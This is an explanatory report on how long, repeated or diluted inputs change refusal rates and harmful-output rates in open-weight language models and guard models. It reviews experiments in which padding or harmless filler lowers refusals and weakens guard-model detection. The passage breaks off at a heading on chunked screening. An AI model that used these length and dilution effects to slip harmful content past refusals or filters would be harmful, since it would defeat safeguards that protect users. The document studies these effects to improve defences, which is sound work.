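# How input length affects harmful outputs in open-weight language models near their context limits

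## Context limits, refusals and harmful response rates

A large language model is a neural network that continues text one token at a time. A token is usually a word or part of a word. Every model can handle only a limited number of tokens at once. The maximum that its developer documents, counting input and output together, is its context window, or context limit. Meta's Llama 2, from 2023, has a window of 4,096 tokens, which is a few pages of English. Several models released in 2026 have windows of a million tokens.

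Developers also train chat models to refuse some requests. Most tests of that training have used short prompts, and Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) observed in *When Refusals Fail* that very little is known about how refusals change when the input is long. This gap matters especially for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, because there may be no separate filter to block harmful output when the model fails to refuse.

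### The token budget

A model generates its output one token at a time. At each step, it uses the whole sequence so far to compute a probability for every possible next token, picks one and adds it to the end. Input and output therefore form one sequence, and both count against the context window.

A model's context window must hold both the text to be translated and the translation. If the two are of similar length, a model with a 4,096-token window can translate a text of about 2,048 tokens. If the text is longer, the software that runs the model may reject the input, delete part of it (truncation) or let the translation break off in the middle. In *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks*, Chu, Qu and colleagues (2026) applied this rule in their experiments on length by capping the supplied text at half of each model's window, which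 gave 2,048 tokens for Llama 2 and 4,096 for Llama 3.

The half is a special case. If W is the window, I the length of the instruction and r the length of the output relative to the text, then

T ≤ (W − I) / (1 + r).

The amount of text that brings a model to its context limit depends on the task. With a 20-token instruction and a translation as long as the original (r = 1), the 4,096-token model can take 2,038 tokens of text. If the translation needs 1.5 times as many tokens as the original, which can happen when a model's vocabulary suits one language better than another, the limit drops to 1,630. If the task is a summary a tenth as long as the text, the limit rises to about 3,700.

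Many recent models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, which also takes up space in the context. Some models keep reasoning from earlier turns there. DeepSeek-V4 does this for the whole conversation in tasks that use tools, according to the developer's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026).

### Documented, trained and effective length

Three current open-weight models have documented context windows of one million tokens. NVIDIA's catalogue page *DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813* (2026) lists that figure as the input length of the August release of DeepSeek V4 Pro. Moonshot AI's product page *Kimi K3* and Z.ai's documentation page *GLM-5.3* list the same figure for their models. The two Llama models have far smaller windows.

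| Model | Documented window (tokens) | Half the window | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 4,096 | 2,048 | Chu and colleagues |
| Llama 3 | 8,192 | 4,096 | Chu and colleagues |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1,000,000 | 500,000 | NVIDIA |
| Kimi K3 | 1 million | 500,000 | Moonshot AI |
| GLM-5.3 | 1 million | 500,000 | *GLM-5.3* |

A 2,000-token input nearly exhausts Llama 2's context window on a translation task but takes up only 0.2% of GLM-5.3's. Input length and closeness to the context limit are therefore different properties, and a finding about one may not apply to the other.

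Z.ai caps the output of GLM-5.3 at 128K tokens (K stands for thousand), and the model's reasoning, which users cannot switch off, presumably counts toward that cap. A translation in a single response can therefore cover at most about 128K tokens of text, well under half the context window. Text and translation together would fill roughly a quarter of the window, so the kind of translation test that brings Llama 2 to its context limit would leave GLM-5.3 far from its own, at least through Z.ai's service.

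A model's documented context window can differ from the sequence lengths used in training. Training on long sequences takes a lot of compute, so developers usually begin with short ones. DeepSeek-AI trained V4 on sequences of 4K tokens, then 16K, 64K and finally 1M, which is also its documented window. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model trained on sequences of up to 128K tokens but supported to 256K with YaRN, a method that rescales the model's position encoding (its way of representing where each token is). The developers also tested the model at 512K, but only on whether it could find a planted item, and they explicitly do not claim to support that length.

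Effective length is the input length up to which a model still performs a given task well. It is often shorter than the context window, and it varies with the task and the model's settings. On MRCR, a test of retrieving material from earlier in the context, DeepSeek-AI found that V4's performance was very stable up to 128K tokens and visibly weaker beyond that, though still strong at one million tokens compared with other models. At one million tokens, the Pro version scored 83.5 with maximum reasoning effort and 44.7 with reasoning off. On CorpusQA, which DeepSeek-AI considers closer to real use, it scored 62.0 and 35.6 at the same length in the same two settings.

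The support for Kimi K3's million-token context window is narrower. Moonshot AI replaced most of the model's usual attention layers, which relate tokens to one another, and removed position encoding entirely. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) points out that the evidence for the window consists of benchmark scores, and that nobody has yet measured whether the new mechanism works as designed at that length.

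Refusal at long input lengths has to be tested separately, because retrieval and question-answering tests don't measure it. A model that can still find a sentence 128K tokens back may or may not still refuse a harmful task at that length.

### What open weights change

DeepSeek released the V4 weights under the MIT License, which lets almost anyone use and alter them. Moonshot AI published the full weights of Kimi K3 under its own licence, and Z.ai's model card for *GLM-5.3* lists software for running the model locally. Anyone who runs a model locally makes decisions that a hosted service would otherwise make.

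Readers cannot infer the context limit used in a particular experiment from the model's documented window. For one benchmark, Z.ai ran GLM-5.3 with a maximum context of 300,000 tokens, well below the documented window. It set the maximum generation length to 163,840 tokens, above the 128K cap on its hosted service, which suggests that the cap applies to the service and not to the weights. DeepSeek-AI limited its own coding and search tests of V4 to 512K tokens. An operator can also set the limit above the documented window, but the model may not produce usable text there.

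The operator also decides whether to filter the model's inputs or outputs, often with a guard model, a separate model that labels text as safe or unsafe. Chu and colleagues ran the open-weight models themselves, using the serving program vLLM, and tested filters in a separate experiment, so their main figures for these models describe the models alone. Hadeliya and colleagues reached all four of their models through commercial providers, and they concede that they cannot fully separate the effects of the providers' safety filters from the models' own behaviour. This includes DeepSeek-V3.1, whose open weights allow an unfiltered test only if researchers run the model themselves.

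Minor settings such as temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses each token, can also matter. Chu and colleagues set the temperature to 0.01 rather than zero because Vicuna, an early open-weight chat model, often produced nearly meaningless text at zero.

### Harmful requests and harmless tasks

Some safety tests give a model a harmful request, one that the usage policy forbids whatever text comes with it. Others give it a harmless task, such as translating or summarising, to perform on a harmful document. Chu and colleagues studied the second kind with nine everyday tasks, including translation, polishing, summarising and story writing, and 1,357 harmful texts that averaged about 311 tokens.

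Chu and colleagues argue that a model should stop when it encounters such material, as one international translators' association requires of its members in its code of ethics. Some will dispute the comparison, because a content moderator or a court may need the very translation that a test counts as a failure, and the model usually cannot identify who is asking. The researchers reply, in effect, that their texts are severe cases, such as targeted harassment and graphic violence, which should not appear even in an explanatory setting. They grant that a model could refuse too much when the material is milder. They also base their categories of harm on OpenAI's usage policies, so their rates reflect one company's definition of harm.

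Researchers lengthen an input differently depending on whether the request or the document is harmful. A harmful request is typically a sentence or two, so they have to add other text around it. When the task is harmless but the document is harmful, the document makes up most of the input, so they can use a longer one.

### The two rates

The refusal rate is the share of responses in which the model declines the task. Hadeliya and colleagues had a second language model flag the refusals and divided their number by the number of test samples. The harmful response rate is the share of test inputs whose response counts as harmful:

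harmful response rate = h / t,

where t is the number of inputs tested and h the number that led to a harmful response. Chu and colleagues compute it separately for each task.

The refusal rate and the harmful response rate don't always add up to one, because some responses are neither refusals nor harmful. Suppose a model is asked to translate 100 harmful texts. It refuses 30, translates 50 and gives confused or unreadable answers to the other 20. Its refusal rate is 0.30 and its harmful response rate is 0.50. Subtracting the refusal rate from one would overstate the harmful response rate as 0.70.

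Small samples limit what either rate can show. Chu and colleagues tested length on 94 texts, all from the hate category, so a single response changes the rate by about 0.011. Hadeliya and colleagues also report a harm score between 0 and 1, based on how much of a harmful multi-step task the model completes. Because the score gives partial credit, 0.5 does not mean that half the responses were harmful.

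### Repetition, dilution and padding

The three common ways to lengthen an input differ in what they leave unchanged. As a harmless example, suppose the task is to translate a 100-token paragraph about a leaking roof, which stands in for the harmful passage. Each method below brings the supplied text to 800 tokens.

| Method | Input | What stays the same | What changes besides length |
|---|---|---|---|
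| Repetition | Eight copies of the roof paragraph, all to translate | The meaning, and the share of roof text (100%) | The number of copies; the length of the output |
| Dilution | The roof paragraph and seven paragraphs on other subjects, all to translate | The roof paragraph and the instruction | The share of roof text, now 12.5%; the range of subjects; the length of the output |
| Padding | A request to translate the roof paragraph only, with 700 tokens of other text before or after it | The request and the output it calls for | The share of roof text in the whole input; often the distance between the request and the start of the answer |

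Repetition comes closest to changing only the input's length. But the resulting document is unusual, because people seldom ask for a translation of the same paragraph repeated eight times. Chu and colleagues also acknowledge that the copies may introduce small linguistic artefacts.

Harmful text can be diluted without changing the input's length. Chu and colleagues fixed the input at ten passages of about 100 tokens each and varied the number of harmful passages from one to ten. The harmful passages were copies of a single text and always came first. This design separates the share of harmful text from total length, but not from the number of copies, since an input that is 30 percent harmful always contains three copies of the passage. If researchers instead add harmless passages to a fixed harmful one, the input grows as the harmful share falls, and they cannot tell from the result alone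 which change mattered.

Padding, like dilution, lowers the share of harmful text in the input, but the added text is not part of the material the model has to work on. Hadeliya and colleagues used four kinds of padding: random tokens, passages of fiction, encyclopedia articles related to the task, and descriptions of other tasks. The last kind fits this definition less well, because a model given several task descriptions may be unable to tell which one the user means. The researchers placed the padding either before the task, as if earlier work had filled the context window, or after it, so that all of the padding came between the task and the start of the model's response.

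The methods also use different amounts of the context window. With repetition or dilution, the model has to translate all 800 tokens, so input and output total about 1,600 tokens. With padding, it translates only the 100-token paragraph, for a total of about 900. A model with a 4,096-token window therefore reaches its limit at about 2,048 tokens of supplied text with repetition or dilution, and at nearly 4,000 with padding.

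## Experiments that repeat the same passage

Chu and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether length alone changes how often a model produces harmful text. They repeated a short harmful passage to reach the input length they wanted, then gave the model an ordinary task to perform on the repeated text. On four of the six models, the harmful response rate fell slightly as they added copies. Once the input was long, the rate rose by up to 0.078 on Llama 2 and 0.211 on Llama 3.

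### How the test worked

The passages came from the 94 hate texts in the researchers' dataset. To produce these texts, an uncensored model, trained to comply with every request, answered 50 questions five times each. The researchers kept the answers that OpenAI's moderation classifier labelled harmful. The full texts average 276 tokens. For the length test, Chu and colleagues cut and rewrote each one to about 100 tokens and confirmed, by hand and with the classifier, that the short versions were still harmful.

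The main task was translation into traditional Chinese. The researchers repeated the test with topic writing, in which the model writes posts on the subject of the supplied text. Unlike a translation, the posts don't have to get longer when the text does.

At a temperature of 0.01, the models gave nearly the same reply every time. In a preliminary check that ran 50 texts three times, only the GPT models' replies varied, and never enough to change their meaning. Automatic labels had proved unreliable when text length changed, so two annotators with experience in machine-learning safety read the responses independently and settled disagreements by discussion.

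The table shows how many 100-token copies fit under the cap of half the context window and how the harmful response rate changed in translation.

| Model | Context window (tokens) | Cap on supplied text | Copies that fit | Change in harmful response rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 4,096 | 2,048 | 20 | Rise of up to 0.078 |
| Vicuna | 4,096 | 2,048 | 20 | Minor decrease |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 4,096 | 2,048 | 20 | Minor decrease |
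| Llama 3 | 8,192 | 4,096 | 40 | Rise of up to 0.211 |
| Gemma | 8,192 | 4,096 | 40 | Minor decrease |
| GPT-4 Turbo | At least 128,000 | At least 64,000 | At least 640 | Minor decrease |

### Confused replies, and models with little left to lose

When the researchers read the responses, they found that the small decreases in the harmful response rate came from confused replies, such as asking the user to stop sending the same text, rather than from refusals. Someone who saw only the falling rate might wrongly conclude that these models had become more careful.

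Chu and colleagues conclude that, for most models, length is fairly weakly related to the harmful response rate when the meaning hardly changes. Four of the six models fit this conclusion, but the evidence is weaker than that count suggests. GPT-3.5 Turbo almost never refused, so its harmful response rate had little or no room to rise. In the translation task, the rate was already 1.000 on the full-length hate texts. The researchers describe Vicuna's defences as weak too.

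The results for Gemma and GPT-4 Turbo are more informative. When the researchers kept one harmful passage and replaced the other nine copies with harmless text, the harmful response rate rose by 0.489 on Gemma and by 0.322 on GPT-4 Turbo, so the rates at ten copies were at most about 0.51 and 0.68. Both models could have produced many more harmful translations as the number of copies increased, but they did not.

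The Llama models probably gave very few harmful responses to short inputs. In the main experiment, which used full-length texts and automatic labels, Llama 2 gave no harmful responses to the 94 hate texts across all nine tasks, and Llama 3 gave about two harmful responses in 846. These figures do not apply exactly to the length test, which used shortened passages and human labels, but they suggest that both models usually refused this material when it was short. A loss of refusals would therefore be easiest to see in these models.

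In topic writing, Llama 2 and Llama 3 followed the same upward trend, but much more weakly. The researchers attribute this to the task. It was one of the two that least often led to harmful responses in their main experiment, with an average rate of 0.071 across nine models, compared with 0.512 for translation. Writing its own posts gives a model fewer opportunities to reproduce the supplied text. The weaker trend could mean that length matters less in this task, or only that harmful responses were unlikely at any length.

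### Seven passages and nineteen

Chu and colleagues publish rates but no counts, and the two increases they report, 0.078 and 0.211, do not fit the 94 passages mentioned in their setup. With 94 passages, seven more harmful responses would raise the rate by 0.074 and eight would raise it by 0.085. Nineteen more would raise it by 0.202 and 20 would raise it by 0.213. Both reported increases fit 90 passages, since 7/90 rounds to 0.078 and 19/90 rounds to 0.211.

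This reconstruction is not in the paper, but other numbers in the paper support it. In the researchers' test of the harmful passage's position, Llama 3's highest rate was 0.800, which is 72/90 and can't be obtained from a total of 94. For a comparison between identical and different passages, they say they chose 90 at random and set four aside as extra material. They probably used the same 90 in all their tests with shortened passages. The safety-check experiment used the full-length texts, and its rate of 0.277 for GPT-3.5 Turbo is consistent with a total of 94, since 26/94 rounds to 0.277.

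If this is right, the rise is seven passages on Llama 2 and 19 on Llama 3. The researchers report no confidence intervals or significance tests. Because each passage served as its own comparison, it would be useful to know how many passages changed from a harmless response to a harmful one and how many changed the other way, but the researchers published only the difference between the two counts.

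That missing detail matters a lot for Llama 2. If length had no effect, each passage whose outcome changed would be equally likely to change in either direction.

| Model | Changed to harmful | Changed back | Net rise | Probability of a split at least this uneven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 7 | 0 | 7 | 1.6% |
| Llama 2 | 9 | 2 | 7 | 6.5% |
| Llama 3 | 19 | 0 | 19 | Less than 0.001% |
| Llama 3 | 39 | 20 | 19 | About 2% |

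These probabilities come from an exact sign test on hypothetical splits, since the actual splits are unpublished. On Llama 2, two passages changing in the opposite direction would be enough to raise the probability above the usual 5% threshold. On Llama 3, the probability would stay below 5% even with many more such changes.

Even so, the calculation overstates the evidence for both results. The published increases are the largest found at any length, on the two models out of six that showed a rise, and the largest of several noisy differences tends to overestimate the true effect. The passages are also not independent. The 94 texts answer at most 50 questions, so some are different answers to the same question, and a model that translates one is presumably more likely to translate the other. For these passages, the effect on Llama 3 is probably real, though its size is uncertain, and the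 effect on Llama 2 could be due to chance.

Neither result supports an estimate for other kinds of harm. The nine models in the main experiment gave the fewest harmful responses in the hate category, an average of 0.883 out of nine tasks, compared with 4.813 for graphic violence. If a model seldom refuses requests in a category, there are fewer refusals that longer input could remove.

### How close to the limit the models came

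Chu and colleagues found the increases when the supplied text approached the maximum input length, which in their experiment was half the context window. A model that refuses usually does so in the first words of its reply, when the context contains only the input, so about half of Llama 3's window was still empty when it started to translate instead of refusing.

Even the longest inputs may have left more than half of each model's context window unused. The researchers plot length on a logarithmic scale and label the single passage n = 0, which suggests that they doubled the number of copies at each step. If so, the longest inputs under the caps were 16 copies for Llama 2 (about 1,600 tokens) and 32 copies for Llama 3 (about 3,200 tokens), each filling 39% of the model's window.

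The translation could still have run into the context limit. If the Chinese took 1.5 times as many tokens as the English, a 1,600-token English passage and its translation would total 4,000 tokens, nearly all of Llama 2's window. This could affect how a translation ends, but it can't easily explain why the model started translating instead of refusing.

Gemma had the same window and cap as Llama 3, but its harmful response rate did not rise. Filling half the window is therefore not enough to weaken refusals. Something else about the Llama models must contribute, perhaps their safety training or the input lengths Meta trained them on, but the experiment can't separate these possibilities.

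To test refusals close to the limit, researchers would need a task with a short output, such as stating a document's topic in one sentence. The text could then fill nearly the whole window before the model answers or refuses. When Chu and colleagues let the open-weight models run past the window, most of the output was garbled.

The length test also omits GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3, the newest open-weight model in the study. The researchers attribute such gaps to computing costs and limited access. A translation test would have revealed little about Qwen3, because it already gave a harmful response to 95.6% of all the texts in the main experiment, but a task that it refuses more often might have been informative. Qwen3's context window holds at least 128,000 tokens, so filling half of it would take at least 640 copies of a 100-token passage. For the open-weight models with million-token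 windows, it would take 5,000 copies. The results for Llama 2 and Llama 3 involve at most 40 copies.

### Copies compared with different passages

A model may react to the strangeness of a document that repeats one paragraph. Chu and colleagues have some evidence of this from the comparison that used 90 passages. They built inputs of two to five harmful passages, using either copies of one passage or that passage followed by differently worded harmful ones. The two kinds of input were therefore about equal in length and share of harmful text.

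Gemma, Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-4 Turbo gave fewer harmful translations when the passages differed than when one passage was repeated. GPT-4 Turbo's harmful response rate was 0.30 lower with five different passages than with five copies of the same one. The researchers suggest that different passages give a model more chances to detect the harm. GPT-3.5 Turbo and Vicuna showed no clear difference, which is expected because they rarely refuse.

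Real documents contain different sentences, so the repetition test probably overstates how often these four models would translate an equally long hateful document. The rise on the Llama models could mean that they refuse less as any harmful input gets longer, or only as the number of copies grows. Extending the comparison from 500 tokens to 2,000 or 4,000 would help decide between these explanations, but the researchers stopped at five passages.

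### Capability tests with repeated text

Other researchers have repeated harmless text to measure how well models handle it. Their tests contain no harmful material, so they cannot show whether a model would refuse it. Researchers can use them to identify which oddities in a model's response to long, repetitive input are unrelated to safety.

In an early example, *Same Task, More Tokens* (Levy, Jacoby and Goldberg, 2024) tested five models on true-or-false questions that they could answer only by combining two facts, each set in its own short paragraph. The input was lengthened from about 250 to 3,000 tokens, in one version by alternating copies of the two paragraphs. The researchers expected no loss of accuracy in this version because the models did not have to search for the relevant facts. Accuracy fell on all five models anyway, though for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 it fell less than with irrelevant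 text. The models are now old, but the design remains useful because it repeats relevant text and asks for a one-word answer, so neither distraction nor a long output can explain the drop.

Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) describes a test in which the output grows with the input. Models were asked to copy exactly a sequence of 25 to 10,000 words, all identical except one, such as a single "apples" among many copies of "apple". Accuracy fell for every model as the sequence got longer, and many models kept writing the repeated word until they reached their output limit. Chroma builds retrieval software, so it has a commercial interest in the weaknesses of long inputs.

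Some models did not always attempt the task. GPT-4.1 refused 2.55% of the time, mostly on inputs of about 2,500 words or more, with a stock apology. Claude Opus 4 declined 2.89% of the time, sometimes citing concerns about reproducing copyrighted text. The open-weight Qwen3-8B failed to attempt 4.21% of the tasks, and at around 5,000 words it began to produce unrelated text about needing a break and going to the beach. Chroma excluded GPT-3.5 Turbo because a content filter had blocked 60.29% of its outputs.

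Nothing in these inputs was harmful, so repetition alone can produce apologies, blocked outputs and unrelated text. A test that repeats harmful passages therefore needs a control that repeats a harmless paragraph the same number of times, with the same task. If the model also refuses or becomes confused on the control, the subject of the text is not the cause. Chu and colleagues describe no such control for length. Their two annotators could recognise a confused reply, but could not tell how often the model would have been just as confused by harmless text of the same length.

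Copying tests also help separate the effects of repetition and length. *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* (2026) reports that current models copy less accurately as strings get longer, and do especially badly on strings with many repeated parts. To test the effect of repetition, the researchers repeated a short random sequence up to a fixed length and then flipped some of the symbols, so fewer flips left more exact repeats at the same length. Although translation is a different task, it also requires a model to keep track of its place in the source, and identical passages make that harder.

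Wang (2026), in *When More Becomes Less*, found that the effect of repetition can change direction within the same prompt. He repeated a single noun up to 30 times and measured the probability that the model would produce that noun next. As he added copies, the probability directly after the repeated block climbed and then levelled off, while the probability one clause later rose and then declined. The average drop per word from this later peak to the 30th copy ranged from 14% to 73% across 13 openly available models. Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, increased the drop in the one model he tested with and without it.

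Wang attributes the decline to exact repetition, not length. The curve rises directly after the block, where the input is just as long, which supports this explanation. His test with substitute text provides weaker support, because replacing the repeated noun with filler of equal length removes the noun from the prompt, and its probability would then be low whatever the cause. The inputs are also tiny compared with any context window. For refusals, the finding is mainly a methodological warning that the response to two or ten copies may not indicate the direction of the response to thirty.

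Repetition can also improve accuracy. In *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025) sent the entire prompt twice to seven models, including the open-weight DeepSeek V3. With reasoning off, accuracy improved significantly in 47 of 70 combinations of model and test, and never fell significantly. Language models read from left to right, so a token can draw only on what comes before it. Repeating the prompt lets every token in the second copy draw on the whole prompt. Adding full stops to reach the same length brought no improvement, which shows that the gains came from the repeated text rather than the extra length.

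These gains and the losses in the other tests can both occur if repetition has more than one effect. A second copy lets the model process the passage again, but a twentieth adds little further benefit and makes the input longer and stranger. Leviathan and colleagues also repeated the instruction, whereas the harmful-text experiment repeated only the passage. Whether a second copy makes a model better at detecting harm, or only better at translating, is untested.

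### Does each copy add evidence?

*Not All Answers Are Contextually Persuadable* (Hu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) argues mathematically that repeating a passage need not push a model further with each copy until it changes its answer. The paper considers a prompt with a question of m tokens, followed by an assertion of T tokens repeated N times and a closing part of n tokens, for a total length of m + NT + n. It analyzes what happens to the model's prediction as N grows without limit.

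A language model combines information from earlier tokens in its attention layers. For each earlier token t, the layer computes a score s(t), which measures how relevant the token is, and a vector v(t), which holds the information it contributes. The output is a weighted average:

a = Σ exp(s(t)) v(t) / Σ exp(s(t)).

More copies add terms to both the top and the bottom of this fraction. In models that use rotary position embedding (RoPE), which marks a token's position by rotating parts of its internal vectors, the score varies with distance but stays within fixed bounds. In the first layer, each copy also contributes the same vectors. Hu and colleagues prove that the two sums, each divided by the number of tokens, approach fixed values, so their ratio does too. They then extend the result through the remaining layers to the probabilities for the next token.

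The model's prediction therefore settles as more copies are added, at a point that depends on the question and the model. In the examples, some answers changed immediately, some only after many repetitions, and some never.

If the same holds for harmful passages, the probability of a refusal should level off as the number of copies grows, at a different level for each passage. That would fit the nearly flat results on Gemma and GPT-4 Turbo. It fits the Llama models less well, since their harmful response rates rose considerably only at the longest inputs. A late change is compatible with the theorem, which does not specify how many copies a model needs before the probability levels off. But the proof assumes an infinite context window, so it doesn't account for any effect of approaching a real model's limit. We therefore can't tell from the theorem whether the Llama rates rose because of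 the number of copies or because the inputs were longer than the models' safety training had prepared them for.

### Asking for a safety check first

Chu and colleagues also tried a simple remedy, telling the model before the translation task to check whether the supplied text was in violation and then proceed step by step. The harmful response rate fell below 0.050 on Gemma, Vicuna, Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-4 Turbo, and from 1.000 to 0.277 on GPT-3.5 Turbo.

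Each model also acted on its own verdict in more than 93.5% of cases, refusing after it called a text harmful and going ahead after it called one harmless. The researchers infer that the models could already recognise the harm but often didn't check for it. The clearest examples are Vicuna and GPT-3.5 Turbo, which refused so few texts without the check. Part of the improvement might come from the instruction to work step by step, which the ordinary prompt lacked. The experiment does not separate the effect of that instruction from the effect of the check.

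The remedy is unproven for long inputs. The researchers tested it on the full-length hate texts, which average 276 tokens, but not on the repeated passages that raised the Llama models' rates. The check depends on the model following instructions in order, which Levy and colleagues found can fail as inputs get longer. When they asked models to write out their reasoning before answering, most of the models increasingly gave the answer first as inputs grew towards 3,000 tokens. A model that did the same here would translate the text before checking it.

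## Experiments that dilute harmful text

In most real documents, harmful text has other text around it. Adding harmless text to a harmful passage makes the input longer and also reduces the proportion of it that is harmful. A 100-token passage makes up all of a 100-token input, 10% of a 1,000-token input and 1% of a 10,000-token input. If a model refuses the shortest input and translates the longest, the cause could be the greater length or the smaller proportion of harmful text.

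### Ten passages, from one harmful to all ten

Chu and colleagues again used translation as the main task in their mixture test and kept the length at ten passages, or about 1,000 tokens. On four of the six models, the harmful response rate was much lower when all ten passages were harmful than when only one was.

| Model | Fall in harmful response rate, from 10% to 100% harmful | Equivalent number of passages out of 90 | Change in the length test |
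|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 0.489 | 44 | Minor decrease |
| Llama 2 | 0.344 | 31 | Rise of up to 0.078 |
| Llama 3 | 0.289 | 26 | Rise of up to 0.211 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.322 | 29 | Minor decrease |

The passage counts assume a total of 90, which also fits the rates in the length test. The only figure published for topic writing is a difference of 0.074 on GPT-4 Turbo. That fits seven out of 94 rather than any count out of 90, so the total may have differed between tasks.

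The rate clearly fell overall on these four models, though not at every step. GPT-3.5 Turbo translated nearly everything, whatever the share of harmful text. Vicuna's rate fell as that share shrank, mainly because its output became unstable. In a separate test, the position of the harmful passage also affected the models' responses.

The number of harmful copies also changes in this test, but adding copies barely changed the rates for Gemma and GPT-4 Turbo in the length test, so the harmless text probably caused their results here.

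The case is a little weaker for the Llama models, because their rates rose with more copies. But those increases came near the longest inputs, and the mixture test used at most ten copies. The context limit is also an unlikely explanation, since 1,000 tokens fill at most a quarter of any of these models' context windows.

Translating a mostly harmless document is also easier to justify than translating a wholly harmful one, because a refusal would deny the user translations of nine harmless passages along with the harmful one. A model could translate the nine and omit the harmful one, which would count as neither a full refusal nor a harmful response.

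### Finding harmful sentences in a list

The models in the mixture test may have refused less often because they failed to notice the harmful passage. Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2025) tested detection directly in *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*, using three open-weight chat models: Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B. They mixed harmful and harmless sentences from datasets of hate speech, offensive language and toxic comments, numbered them, and asked each model to list the numbers of the harmful ones.

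In one test, the researchers fixed the input at 600, 1,500, 3,000 or 6,000 tokens and made 5%, 10%, 25% or 50% of it harmful. They ran each combination 128 times with different sentences. They also tested Qwen2.5 and Mistral, which have 32K-token context windows, on inputs of 15,000 and 30,000 tokens. In a separate dilution test, they kept the number of harmful sentences fixed and added harmless ones, up to a total of 200.

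The experiments measured recall, the share of harmful sentences that the model found, and precision, the share of flagged sentences that were harmful. Recall was higher when a larger share of the input was harmful and lower when the input was longer. In the dilution test, recall and precision both fell. The models still estimated the number of harmful sentences fairly well, but they often flagged the wrong ones.

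The researchers plotted these results as curves and gave exact figures for a baseline in which the model judged one sentence at a time. Llama 3 found 98.44% of the toxic comments and 89.14% of the hate speech there. Its recall on the mixed lists stayed below the baseline, even though the longest lists fitted within its 8,192-token window.

Precision is less informative here because it depends on how many harmless sentences there are to flag by mistake. In the baseline, Llama 3's precision on toxic comments was 28.35% on the full dataset, where about 11% of comments are toxic. It rose to 76.37% when the researchers used equal numbers of toxic and harmless comments, while recall stayed at about 98%. Precision rose because there were fewer harmless comments to misclassify, not because the model had become better at recognising toxicity. Some of the improvement in precision at higher shares of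 harmful text must have the same cause.

The effect of length is also hard to isolate in this task. At about 30 tokens per sentence, a 600-token list that is 25% harmful contains roughly five harmful sentences, and a 6,000-token list contains 50. The longer input requires a longer answer, so models may miss some sentences because listing them all is difficult. The lists also lack the structure of a real document. This keeps the subject and flow of the text from affecting the result, but harmful sentences could be easier or harder to detect in a coherent narrative.

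### Harmless filler and repeated text in guard models

In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) compared how dilution and repetition affect guard models, which label text as safe or unsafe. They took labelled samples from 17 public safety benchmarks and built inputs of eight lengths, from 256 to 32,768 words. In one set, they surrounded each sample with passages from English Wikipedia, after removing any passage that a panel of guard models had flagged. In the other, they repeated an unsafe sample until it filled the input.

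With harmless filler, average recall of unsafe inputs fell from 76.04% at 256 words to 25.10% at 32,768 words. With repetition, it fell from 85.41% to 67.50%. The gap between the two sets widened from 9.4 to 42.4 points.

If repetition captures the whole effect of length, length accounts for about 35% of the loss with harmless filler and dilution for the other 65%. Length's share could be higher, because each repeated copy gives the guard model another chance to detect the harm, which may hide some of the effect of length. It could also be lower, because Chen and colleagues suggest that context limits may have caused some of the loss with repetition. An English text of 32,768 words usually takes more than 40,000 tokens, which is too many for some guard models.

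The averages cover 13 guard models. The researchers count 15 because they count the strict and loose settings of two models separately, but their comparison figures match the average for the strict settings only. Including the loose settings gives nearly the same fall, from 73.10% to 22.98%.

| Guard model | Recall at 256 words | Recall at 4,096 words | Recall at 32,768 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-SafeGuard-20B | 83.73% | 81.27% | 68.91% |
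| PolyGuard-7B | 91.86% | 86.95% | 50.32% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B (strict) | 87.86% | 79.95% | 33.45% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 66.14% | 25.86% | 14.50% |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 55.50% | 9.09% | 7.27% |
| WildGuard-7B | 86.36% | 13.73% | 0.09% |
| Average of all 13 | 76.04% | 44.86% | 25.10% |

About three-fifths of the average loss had already occurred by 4,096 words. WildGuard, which is built on a version of Mistral 7B with a 32K window, missed most unsafe inputs at 4,096 words. Those inputs filled only a fraction of the window, so closeness to the context limit can't explain the misses. Not all guard models have this problem, since GPT-OSS-SafeGuard lost only 2.46 points over the same range.

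Almost all of the loss was on unsafe text. Recall of safe inputs fell by only 1.30 points on average, and unparseable outputs account for the largest drops. Chen and colleagues trace the failure to the guard models' attention, which shifts from the unsafe sample to the filler. They found similar losses on six guard models when they replaced the Wikipedia filler with conversations, computer code or Chinese text.

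They also report that recall fell as the unsafe share of the input shrank. For user prompts, recall dropped from 73.7% when at least half the text was unsafe to 31.7% when less than 0.5% was. This is weaker evidence than the comparison with repetition, because the smallest shares occur mainly in the longest inputs, so share and length still vary together.

A smaller study seems to conflict with these findings. In *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?*, She, Peterson and colleagues (2025) added harmless Wikipedia documents to 6,795 harmful requests, as a search tool might do before a chat model answers. With five documents added, five guard models changed their verdicts on the requests in 10.9% of cases on average, and 72% of those changes were from right to wrong. The first document caused most of the changes, and further documents caused few more. The researchers conclude that length is unlikely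 to be the main cause.

Dilution could explain part of this pattern. Each document has at least 1,000 characters, or roughly 170 words, so adding one would reduce a 20-word request to about a tenth of the input, and adding ten would reduce it to about 1%. On Llama Guard 4, the share of changed verdicts that went from right to wrong rose from 55.1% with one document to 94.7% with ten. On Llama Guard 3, it rose from 50.4% to 75.1%. Both guard models therefore continued to get worse with more documents, even though the number of changed verdicts grew only modestly.

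Guard models may fail on long text partly because developers train them on short text. In the 17 benchmarks that Chen and colleagues used, the average sample has fewer than 400 words. One reason developers use short text is that training on long text takes more computing. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal state to detect misuse, whose developers deliberately avoided training them on long inputs for this reason.

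### Screening in chunks

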